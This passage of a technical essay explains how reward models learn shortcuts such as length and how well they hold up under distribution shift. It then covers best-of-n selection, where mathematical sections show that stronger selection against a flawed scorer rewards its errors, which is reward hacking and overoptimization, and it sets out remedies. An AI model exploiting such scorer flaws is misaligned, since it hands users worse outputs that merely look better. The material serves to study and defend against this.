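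The results also provide little evidence of how well the judge can choose among the best of fifty critiques. A judge that now recognises worthless critiques will make fewer disastrous choices, but the experiment does not show how well it can tell a critique worth 0.7 from one worth 0.9.

### How a shortcut forms

Scott and Roberts suspected shortcut learning in their Reddit models, which can start with a cue as simple as length. Suppose the longer critique is better in 80 percent of the training pairs, perhaps because careful experts wrote most of the long ones. A model can detect length much more easily than it can check whether an objection is sound, so favouring length is a quick way to lower the loss early in training.

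If the model only knew which critique was longer, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when the longer one had an 80 percent chance of winning. This corresponds to a lead in score of

log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

Such a model would correctly order 80 percent of the training pairs and about 80 percent of held-out pairs from the same source, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

The shortcut also slows further learning. At the start of training, when both critiques have equal scores, the slope of the loss is 0.5 for every pair. Once the model scores longer critiques higher, the slope falls to 0.2 for the four fifths of pairs that length predicts correctly. Those pairs then contribute much less to training the model to recognise sound objections.

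A reward model that has learned to prefer longer critiques can fail when the team switches to a new generator. Length doesn't help if the new generator's critiques are all about equally long, and it misleads the model if the generator tends to pad its weak critiques. If the longer critique is the worse one in 70 percent of pairs, a model that always prefers the longer critique gets only 30 percent right, which is worse than guessing.

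Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, observed this pattern in models trained on human preferences. They used RM-Bench, which sorts pairs of responses into easy ones, where the presentation favors the better response, and hard ones, where it favors the worse. A reward model built on Qwen3-4B with the plain Bradley-Terry loss got 91.3 percent of the easy pairs right but only 41.3 percent of the hard ones. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, got 90.3 and 49.8 percent.

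A cue such as length can raise a reward model's scores in one dataset and lower them in another. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models for mathematics gave longer solutions markedly lower scores. A team therefore has to check whether its reward model favours long answers.

Benchmarks contain such cues as well. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that distinguish correct from incorrect responses in RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, certain apologetic refusals appeared only in correct responses. In the questions that test whether a response stays on topic, nine of the ten features that best distinguished the responses involved length or formatting rather than words, and most of them marked incorrect responses. A reward model could score higher on this benchmark by relying on these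 features, but it would lose that advantage on responses without them.

Reward models could also use a generator's general style as a cue. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models give higher or lower scores to responses that are unusually typical of one language model. Such correlations were common but mostly weak. On average they accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how responses were ranked, and for 4 to 16 percent with some language models. This effect alone seems too small to explain the 17.5-point loss that Razin and colleagues saw with a new generator.

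The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites two more measurements of this kind of shift. In one, replacing some of the words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 percent. The other tested generators trained directly on preferences, whose own probabilities can serve as scores. These scores lost up to 7 percent in accuracy when a different model had written the responses, more than separate reward models lost.

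### New wording, new preferences and deliberate disagreements

Several tests from 2026 are designed to find failures that a fixed set of ordinary pairs would miss. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) altered pairs from RM-Bench in ten ways that should not change which response is better. Five changes, such as typing errors or a meaningless web link at the end, affect the prompt. The other five, such as synonyms, extra length or translation into another language, affect the responses. The researchers tested whether each change reliably lowered the probability that each of 26 reward models assigned to the better response.

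On everyday chat, translation lowered this probability for 22 of the 26 models, synonyms for 20, and longer, more detailed responses for only four. The irrelevant web link affected 13 models. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, where quality is a matter of judgment, as it is with philosophical critiques.

These results seem to conflict with those for the conceptual reasoning judge, whose scores hardly changed when critiques were reworded. The models of Mule and colleagues also lost little accuracy on paraphrased ideas. The results may differ because replacing single words produces awkward text or shifts the meaning slightly, whereas a language model's paraphrase reads naturally. The judge also started from a newer and larger language model than most of the models in the audit.

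A change in what people want is harder to test, because the same response must be right for one user and wrong for another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each making a different response the most suitable. When the task was to define armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal response suited a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suited a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

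The best of 24 reward models, one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, ordered 70.0 percent of pairs correctly. It picked the most suitable of the four responses 49.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, did about as well when prompted to rank all four responses at once, with 69.8 and 49.3 percent. But it gave the same order for all three phrasings of a request in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for the Skywork model.

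The low accuracy suggests that these models score responses largely by general quality and only partly by what the prompt asks for. A team that wants short critiques therefore cannot rely on the reward model to favor them just because the prompt says "be brief". However, language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so some of the apparent errors may be cases where a real user would have been happy with several of the responses.

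Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for the responses on which reward models disagree most. They had language models write five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ten reward models scored them all. The researchers put each model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For two reward models *A* and *B*, they then looked for the responses 1 and 2 with the largest value of

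|(*A*₁ − *A*₂) − (*B*₁ − *B*₂)|

where *A*₁ is the score that model *A* gives response 1, and so on. This value is high when one model strongly prefers response 1 and the other strongly prefers response 2. Taking the ten most contested pairs for each of the 45 combinations of reward models gave 450 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response in each was better. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5 percent of the time.

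The resulting ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the verdict on 91.6 percent of its contested pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that does well on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9 percent. When two models disagree, one of them has to be wrong, so the average agreement across all ten models is about 50 percent. The last-place score therefore does not mean that the model is wrong three quarters of the time in ordinary use.

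The scaling may also have disadvantaged some models. A single extreme score widens a model's range, so scaling shrinks the differences between its other scores. The contested pairs for that model are then mostly ones that the other model scores far apart, and the other model is more likely to rank those correctly.

Even so, the audit by Zang and colleagues gives similar evidence. The winner of the competition showed no reliable loss under any of the ten changes on chat, while the model that came last showed a reliable loss under six. The last-place model had the second-highest pairwise accuracy in the main results of Zhou and Li, at 68.0 percent, so skill at matching a response to a stated preference apparently does not protect a reward model from other kinds of shift.

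### What training can do about it

An early remedy tries to protect what the language model knew before it became a reward model. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, and the first updates can damage useful features in the rest of the model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original layer that predicts text and trained it alongside the scoring layer, using

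loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss

where α sets the balance between the two. In the version that worked best overall, the text loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the preferred response. Since both layers use the same hidden states, those states have to remain useful for writing text and cannot specialise entirely in telling the training pairs apart.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2B, using pairs from the same source as the training data and from two other collections of human judgments, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

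| Training pairs | Method | Same source (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Plain | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The method helped more on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones, and more with less data. HHH-Alignment has only a couple of hundred pairs, so its figures could be off by several points, but the direction is the same in every comparison. With 40,000 training pairs, a frozen language model with a small trained scorer was 5 points behind the plain reward model on familiar pairs but only 1 to 2 points behind on the other two tests. Much of the plain model's gain from adjusting its hidden states did not carry over to those tests.

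The *Reward Auditor* study tested 26 reward models, including three published ones that use this remedy. For each of the three, confidence still fell under six or seven of the ten changes. The study did not include matched versions without the text loss, so it cannot show whether those would have done worse.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a more recent successor that splits the model's internal representation into a part that should determine quality and a part that should not. When the researchers added a sycophantic opening to responses, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar items and 5.8 on unfamiliar ones, while the factored model lost much less.

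Combining several reward models also helps somewhat. In the experiment with 400,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues got 76.8 percent on HHH-Alignment with a group of three plain models, compared with 73.4 percent with one. But *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that models in such a group often share systematic errors, which averaging cannot remove.

Other methods target a single known cue. For example, a reward model can have two outputs during training, one to predict quality and the other to capture the effect of length, with the second discarded afterward. Such a correction can go too far, because length is sometimes a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two length corrections weakened the link between length and score but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people wanted the longer response,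 the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also argues that removing one cue may make a model rely more on others that correlate with it, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user.

*Counterfactual* training pairs can be built without naming the misleading cue in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list what should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite existing answers so that they became better or worse in just one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the improved version to the original, and the original to the worsened one. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques are a natural example of such a pair.

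The method also attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so any difference in score must come from features that shouldn't count. The target probability for a tie is 0.5, which the model can match only by giving both answers the same score. With critiques, this would mean attaching two critiques of the "ought" argument to an argument about, say, voting systems.

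These additions raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent on safety and 7.2 percent on reasoning. They may work less well for philosophy, where the language model that writes the "improved" critique may be unable to identify what would improve a critique.

*DynaCF* uses altered responses in another way. It applies simple rules to strip formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the preferred response, then measures how much that response's lead over the rejected one changes. If the lead depends heavily on presentation, the pair gets less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss, down to a minimum of a tenth. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, this raised Qwen3-4B from 41.3 to 50.0 percent and Qwen3-8B from 49.8 to 54.4, with almost no loss of accuracy on the easy pairs. The smaller model was no longer misled by presentation on the hard pairs, but it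 did no better than guessing. On RewardBench 2, the 4B model gained 2.6 points and the 8B model gained 0.1.

The weights need regular updates during training because the pairs that encourage a shortcut depend on what the model has learned so far. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5 percent, below that of the plain method.

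Having the reward model write out its reasoning may also help with unfamiliar items. The best reasoning version of the research forecaster got 71.4 percent on familiar pairs and 49.1 percent on the later pairs from other fields, while the version that answered directly got 77.1 and 45.7 percent. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that estimate whether an unfinished solution to a mathematics problem will succeed. A model that reasons in writing had a slightly lower squared error on familiar problems than one that outputs only a number, and less than half the error on much harder problems.

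The gains from adding physics and mathematics papers suggest that more varied training data is the most straightforward remedy. A team can also choose new items for their difficulty. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of the pairs that their ten models disagreed about most, which raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8 to 59.9. The model gained 7.1 points on questions with several right answers but lost 5.4 on staying on topic.

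Razin and colleagues' experiment suggests that when the new generator is already known, the best additional items to rate are its own outputs. For the fifty critiques, this means using part of the rating budget on critiques from the generator that will write them, including some of its most polished bad ones.

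## Choosing the best of many candidates

Once a team has trained and tested a reward model, it can use best-of-*n* to pick one of the fifty critiques. The generator writes *n* candidates independently, the reward model scores them, and the team keeps the one with the highest score. The method needs no further training and works with any generator. It takes *n* times as much generation as a single answer, plus *n* scores, which take little compute unless the reward model writes out its reasoning first. Because the candidates are independent, a team with enough hardware can generate fifty critiques in parallel in little more time than one.

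### How much selection gains

Suppose that, among the critiques a generator writes for one argument, scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

quality = ρ × score + remainder

where the remainder averages zero and is independent of the score. Selection looks only at scores, so the remainder still averages zero for the selected critique. The expected gain over a random critique is therefore

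gain = ρ × *M*ₙ

where *M*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. With a correlation of 0.6, the pick beats the average critique by 0.62, 1.06 and 1.41 standard deviations. If the critiques' true quality averages 0.40 on the experts' scale with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of 64 by score would average about 0.61. A perfect scorer would reach 0.75.

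*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that *M*ₙ is the most that any selection rule can gain when quality is normally distributed, and that it approaches √(2 log *n*) as *n* grows, where log is the natural logarithm. The gain therefore grows very slowly. With a scorer whose correlation with quality is 0.6, going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.44 standard deviations, from 16 to 64 adds 0.35, and from 64 to 256 adds 0.29. Improving the scorer can be a better use of effort than adding candidates, since a scorer with a correlation of 0.8 gains as much from 16 candidates as one with 0.6 gains from 64.

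The relevant correlation is measured across the candidates for a single prompt, not across a whole dataset like LMCA. The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. If all fifty critiques make the same objection equally well, choosing among them gains nothing, even with a perfect scorer.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n changes how likely each text is to reach the user, and researchers measure this change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For each text that best-of-n returns, they divide the probability that best-of-n returns it by the probability that the generator writes it, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is 0 if selection changes nothing.

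It has a simple formula for best-of-n. Let *u* be the share of the generator's possible outputs that a candidate outscores. A single candidate is equally likely to have any *u* from 0 to 1. For the winner to have a given *u*, one of the *n* candidates must land there and the other *n* − 1 must land below it, so the winner's probability density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. This is also the factor by which selection makes an output at that level more likely. At *n* = 50, an output at the very top becomes 50 times as likely. Averaging the logarithm over all winners gives

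KL = ∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The result is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

The derivation assumes that the generator never writes the same text twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a generator has just ten equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 10 = 2.30 however many candidates it writes, but the formula gives 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. With long texts, repeats are so rare that the bound is nearly exact.

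The divergence also limits how much selection can raise average quality. If quality is normally distributed, a method that moves the output by a divergence of *K* can raise the average by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. For the divergence of best-of-64, that limit is 2.52. Best-of-64 with a perfect scorer gains 2.34, which is close to the most any method could gain at the same divergence.

### Why selection finds the scorer's mistakes

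A critique can get the top score because it is good or because it is overrated, and both the highest quality and the largest overestimate grow with the number of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

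Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. A correlation of 0.6 between score and true quality then means that the error has 1.78 times the variance of the quality. The table shows how far the winner's score is above the average, in standard deviations of true quality, and how much of that lead is real.

| Candidates | Lead in score | Real quality | Error |
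|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 2.94 | 1.06 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 3.91 | 1.41 | 2.50 |

Only 36 percent of the winner's lead in score reflects better quality, whatever the number of candidates *n*. The score therefore overstates how good the winner is, but the selected candidate still gets better as *n* grows.

This reassuring result depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose quality and error are both standard normal, and a critique's score, the sum of the two, is 6. The critique is about 8,000 times as likely to have quality 3 and error 3 as quality 0 and error 6, because the normal curve falls so steeply that two moderate values are far more probable than one extreme value. Now suppose quality is still normal, but the probability of a large error *x* falls only as 1/*x*³. An error of 6 is then one-eighth as likely as an error of 3, while a quality of 0 is still about 90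 times as likely as a quality of 3. The critique is therefore about 11 times as likely to have quality 0 and error 6 as quality 3 and error 3.

Distributions like the second are *heavy-tailed*: their extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied keeping only items that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the remaining items grows without bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not heavy-tailed, the average quality of the remaining items falls back to the average of all items. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

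As a crude example, suppose the scorer with a correlation of 0.6 has a bug that gives 1 critique in 100 an enormous score regardless of its quality. If any candidate triggers the bug, the pick is no better than a random critique.

| Candidates | Chance that the bug decides | Gain without the bug | Gain with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.41 | 0.74 |
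| 256 | 92% | 1.70 | 0.13 |

A test on random pairs would hardly notice the bug, since it affects only about 2 percent of them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The Starling 7B reward model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. In a search for token sequences with extreme scores, the highest-scoring sequence reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the Llama model would almost never have written it. This suggests that the errors of these models are light-tailed too, though both models are now old and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

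Light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is standard normal and the scorer is exactly right except on items within one standard deviation of the average, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. An excellent item can then score 6 only if its quality is 6, which almost never happens. An item with a quality of 1 can score 6 only with an error of 5, or 2.5 standard deviations, which is unusual but far more likely. Nearly all the top scores therefore go to mediocre items. Shortcut learning can create this dependence, for example if a reward model that favours length gives its highest scores to padded critiques.

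### Experiments with a model in place of people

Measuring these effects with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then used a small model to select responses and checked the gold model's scores for those responses.

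The gold score first rose and then fell as *n* increased. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve fitted the best-of-n results:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The first term, α*d*, is a steady gain like the one the normal case predicts. The second, β*d*², is the loss from overoptimization. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The researchers chose the curve using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

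The decline is gradual. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.64 at *n* = 4, 0.90 at *n* = 16 and 1.00 at the peak, near *n* = 148. It then falls to 0.95 at *n* = 1,000 and 0.66 at *n* = 60,000. A team using such a scorer to choose among fifty critiques would not have reached the peak.

Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. These were GPT-3 models, and stronger starting models have needed less data, since the conceptual reasoning judge learned a good deal from about 340 rated critiques.

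Gao and colleagues also compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion weights. The larger one gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but both peaked at about the same divergence. Training a generator by reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, though it took much more divergence to reach the same score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form as the one for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the generator directly on preferences, even though those methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

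If the errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold score could never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Their proposed law is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

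√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *K* is the KL divergence. Either the data or the amount of selection sets the limit, and increasing the other one doesn't help.

The peak gain followed √(log *M*) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, where 1 is a perfect fit. Log *M* fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and √*M* much worse, at 0.803, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The trend persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

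Since the divergence of best-of-n is about log *n* − 1, the law suggests how many candidates to choose from. The theory's upper and lower bounds together imply that ten times as many comparisons support roughly 3 to 10 times as many candidates. The theory can't give the number of candidates for a particular number of comparisons, because its formula includes an unknown constant for how well comparisons on some prompts generalise to others. The proof also treats the quality of every response as independent, so a comparison provides no information about similar responses. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, so the experiments support the law better than the proof does.

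Both studies use scores from another language model, the gold model, as the measure of true quality. The gold model and the reward models may share errors that people would not make, and the experiments cannot detect these errors.

### When more candidates make the pick worse

Average accuracy offers little protection against overoptimization. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a scorer's quality by its average squared error on the generator's outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1 and this error is 0.01, the scorer could be off by 0.1 on every critique, or exactly right on 99 percent of them and off by 1 on the rest. If that 1 percent includes all the top scores, best-of-n will mostly return worthless critiques.

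The researchers turned this into a limit for every selection method. Let *C* measure how rare the desired answers are, so that *C* = 100 if they are the best 1 percent of what the generator writes. In the worst case, the pick falls short of the desired answers by at least

¼ √(*C* × average squared error)

With the numbers above, that is 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. Best-of-n can come close to the limit under strict conditions with a well-chosen *n*, but with a flawed scorer its results get worse once *n* is too large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising.

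These guarantees concern average quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives guarantees for the *win rate*, how often the pick beats a rival answer. The win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing picks are, so it suits a team that can tolerate an occasional terrible critique.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that as *n* grows, the true quality of the top-scoring candidate changes direction at most once. They state this as a theorem for any relation between score and quality, which is too strong. Suppose critiques have quality 1 if their scores lie between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and quality 0 otherwise. The top-scoring critique's average quality is 0.30 at *n* = 1, 0.39 at *n* = 2, 0.12 at *n* = 10 and almost 1 at *n* = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold if quality changes direction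 at most once as the score increases. That may be common, but a team should not assume it.

For problems with right and wrong answers, it is possible to say when the decline begins. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the fact that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ꜀ and μ_w and standard deviations σ꜀ and σ_w. With few candidates, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many, the group with the larger spread does, because its extremes reach further. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

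*n*\* = exp( (μ꜀ − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ꜀)² )

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. Then *n*\* is 23 if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, but about 270,000 if they have one of 1.2. A small change in spread can therefore determine whether overoptimization matters in practice.

Yano and colleagues checked this on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each, using six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy sometimes levelled off or declined with more candidates, even though the chance that at least one was correct kept rising. This is stronger evidence than the gold-model experiments because it measures actual correctness and uses good reward models. It also shows a limit of the strong link Malik and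 colleagues found between benchmark accuracy and best-of-16 results, because a scorer that is reliable with 16 candidates may fail with thousands.

### Limiting the number of candidates

The obvious remedy is to stop at a smaller *n*, but finding the right one takes some true ratings. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of candidates that have both scores and true ratings. It converts the scores to percentiles *u* and finds the *n* at which

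∫₀¹ quality(*u*) × (1 + *n* log *u*) × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0

The middle factor changes sign at *u* = e^(−1/*n*), which is the 98th percentile for *n* = 50. Adding a candidate makes picks above this point more likely and picks below it less likely. Going beyond 50 candidates is therefore worthwhile only if the critiques above the 98th percentile are better, on a weighted average, than the picks below it.

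The ratings of the highest-scoring candidates thus matter most. In a random sample of 100 critiques, only about two would lie above the 98th percentile, so a team should choose some critiques for rating by their scores. For example, experts could rate the picks at *n* = 4, 16 and 64 for 20 arguments, which would take at most 60 ratings, or 5 to 15 hours. In the normal example, the average quality of 20 picks would still be uncertain by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the team would notice a collapse in quality but could easily miss a gentle decline.

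Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no ratings. After at least 32 candidates, a program fits two normal curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the scores of correct answers. If the lower curve is wider, the program computes *n*\* and stops once it has that many candidates. With a reward model especially prone to overoptimization, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where accuracy declined as candidates were added, and it needed far fewer candidates. It didn't raise accuracy on the others, where more candidates always help. The rule is risky for philosophical critiques, which don't divide neatly into right and wrong, and it fails if the weak critiques have the higher average score.

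### Trusting the top score less

A team can also keep all the candidates but rely less on small differences at the top. In *soft best-of-n*, which Khalaf and colleagues tested, a program draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). If three critiques score 2, 1 and 0, their chances are 67, 24 and 9 percent when λ = 1. With λ = 3, the top critique's chance rises to 95 percent, and with λ = 0 all three are equally likely.

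In one experiment, the researchers made a scorer that ranked responses perfectly except for the top 5 percent, which it ranked in reverse. Best-of-50 picks a response from that group 92 percent of the time. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10 percent more true quality than ordinary best-of-n. The researchers also trained very small reward models, with 44 million weights, on labels from a larger one. Where these models led to overoptimization, the best λ kept quality at its peak. Where a model's higher scores went with lower true quality throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the scores.

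Another of their methods, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt. The average number can be adjusted smoothly, while *n* in best-of-n must be a whole number. The method nearly achieves the theoretically best trade-off between the reward model's score and KL divergence. It still needs tuning against true ratings, because that trade-off is based only on the reward model's score.

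Soft best-of-n chooses partly by chance, so it sometimes passes over the top-scored critique even when the scorer is right that it is the best. A user who wants only one critique may also not accept one chosen this way.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that penalises the selection rule for making any output much more likely than the generator does. Under this penalty, the ideal rule rejects every candidate below a threshold score and selects among the rest with probability proportional to how far their scores exceed it. Past a certain point, adding candidates no longer raises the scores of the chosen answers. They prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee and does not get worse as *n* grows. On GSM8K, its accuracy held steady where that of best-of-n fell. The method still has a setting for how cautious it is, and a poor choice can lose some of the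 gain.

### Ensembles and uncertain scores

None of these methods can identify which high scores are mistakes. An *ensemble* of several reward models can help identify them, because the models' scores may differ on an item that one of them scores too high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, or taking the average and subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance.

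Suppose three reward models score two critiques:

| Critique | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The average favours A, and the two cautious rules favour B. Caution is right if the same misleading feature led two of the models to overrate A, and wrong if A is an excellent critique that the third model scored too low. Using the lowest score protects against an overrated item as long as at least one model does not overrate it. The average does not, because a single score that is far too high can raise it enough to decide the outcome.

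Averaging still helps with ordinary errors, but only with the part that differs between models. If *k* models have errors with variance *s*² and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the average error is

*s*² × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*)

Averaging the scores of four models like the earlier scorer, each with a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, would give a correlation of 0.83 if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average reaches only 0.69, and adding more such models could not raise it above 0.73. At *n* = 16, the four models with correlated errors would gain 1.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.06 for one model. A single model would gain about as much with nearly twice as many candidates.

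*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models both for choosing among candidates and for reinforcement learning. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from separately pretrained language models did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed used for reward training. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization, because on some outputs all the members made similar errors. If every member has learned from the same ratings that long critiques are good, they will all score a padded critique highly, and the variance penalty will be close to zero.

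An ensemble of five large models also needs about five times the memory and computation for scoring, a drawback that *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes in arguing for estimating uncertainty from a single model. To reduce this burden, ensemble members can share one language model, each with its own scoring layer or LoRA correction. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the LoRA version resisted overoptimization better. That fits the evidence on pretraining, since members with only a separate final layer have less room to differ. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one keeps the memory and computation for scoring low but leaves no disagreement to measure.

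With fifty critiques, a team can also use the scores only to make a shortlist, then have an expert rate the shortlisted ones by hand. An expert can catch mistakes that all the reward models share.

### Ranking with a judge that only compares

Some judges, such as the citation predictors of Tong and colleagues, compare items without scoring them. One can use such a judge to find the best of *n* candidates by holding a tournament.

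A *knockout* needs only *n* − 1 comparisons, or 49 for fifty critiques, but one wrong verdict against the best candidate eliminates it. Suppose the best of 64 critiques has an 80 percent chance of winning each comparison. It must win six in a row, which happens only 26 percent of the time. Making each comparison three times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to 52 percent, if the judge's mistakes were independent.

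In a *round-robin*, the judge compares every candidate with every other, and the one with the most wins ranks first. A single mistaken comparison has little effect on the result. Fifty critiques require 1,225 comparisons, or 2,450 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A compromise is to compare each critique with only a few others and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results.

None of these tournaments can correct a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge favours confident prose, the most confident critique will win most of its comparisons, no matter how many are run. Win rates also can't be compared across prompts, because they average exactly one half within every group.

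### Training an idea generator on win rates

Tong and colleagues used round-robin win rates to train a generator of research ideas, SciThinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each paper it writes a group of *G* ideas, and a citation predictor with 4 billion weights compares every pair. The reward for an idea is

reward = wins / (*G* − 1)

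The researchers trained the generator on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025 and tested it on 200 other papers from the same months.

For each test paper, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the trained or the untrained generator had proposed the idea with more potential impact, and the majority vote decided the winner. The trained version with 30 billion weights won 81.5 percent of these comparisons, and the one with 4 billion won 76.5 percent. On 200 papers from August to December, they won 83.0 and 76.0 percent.

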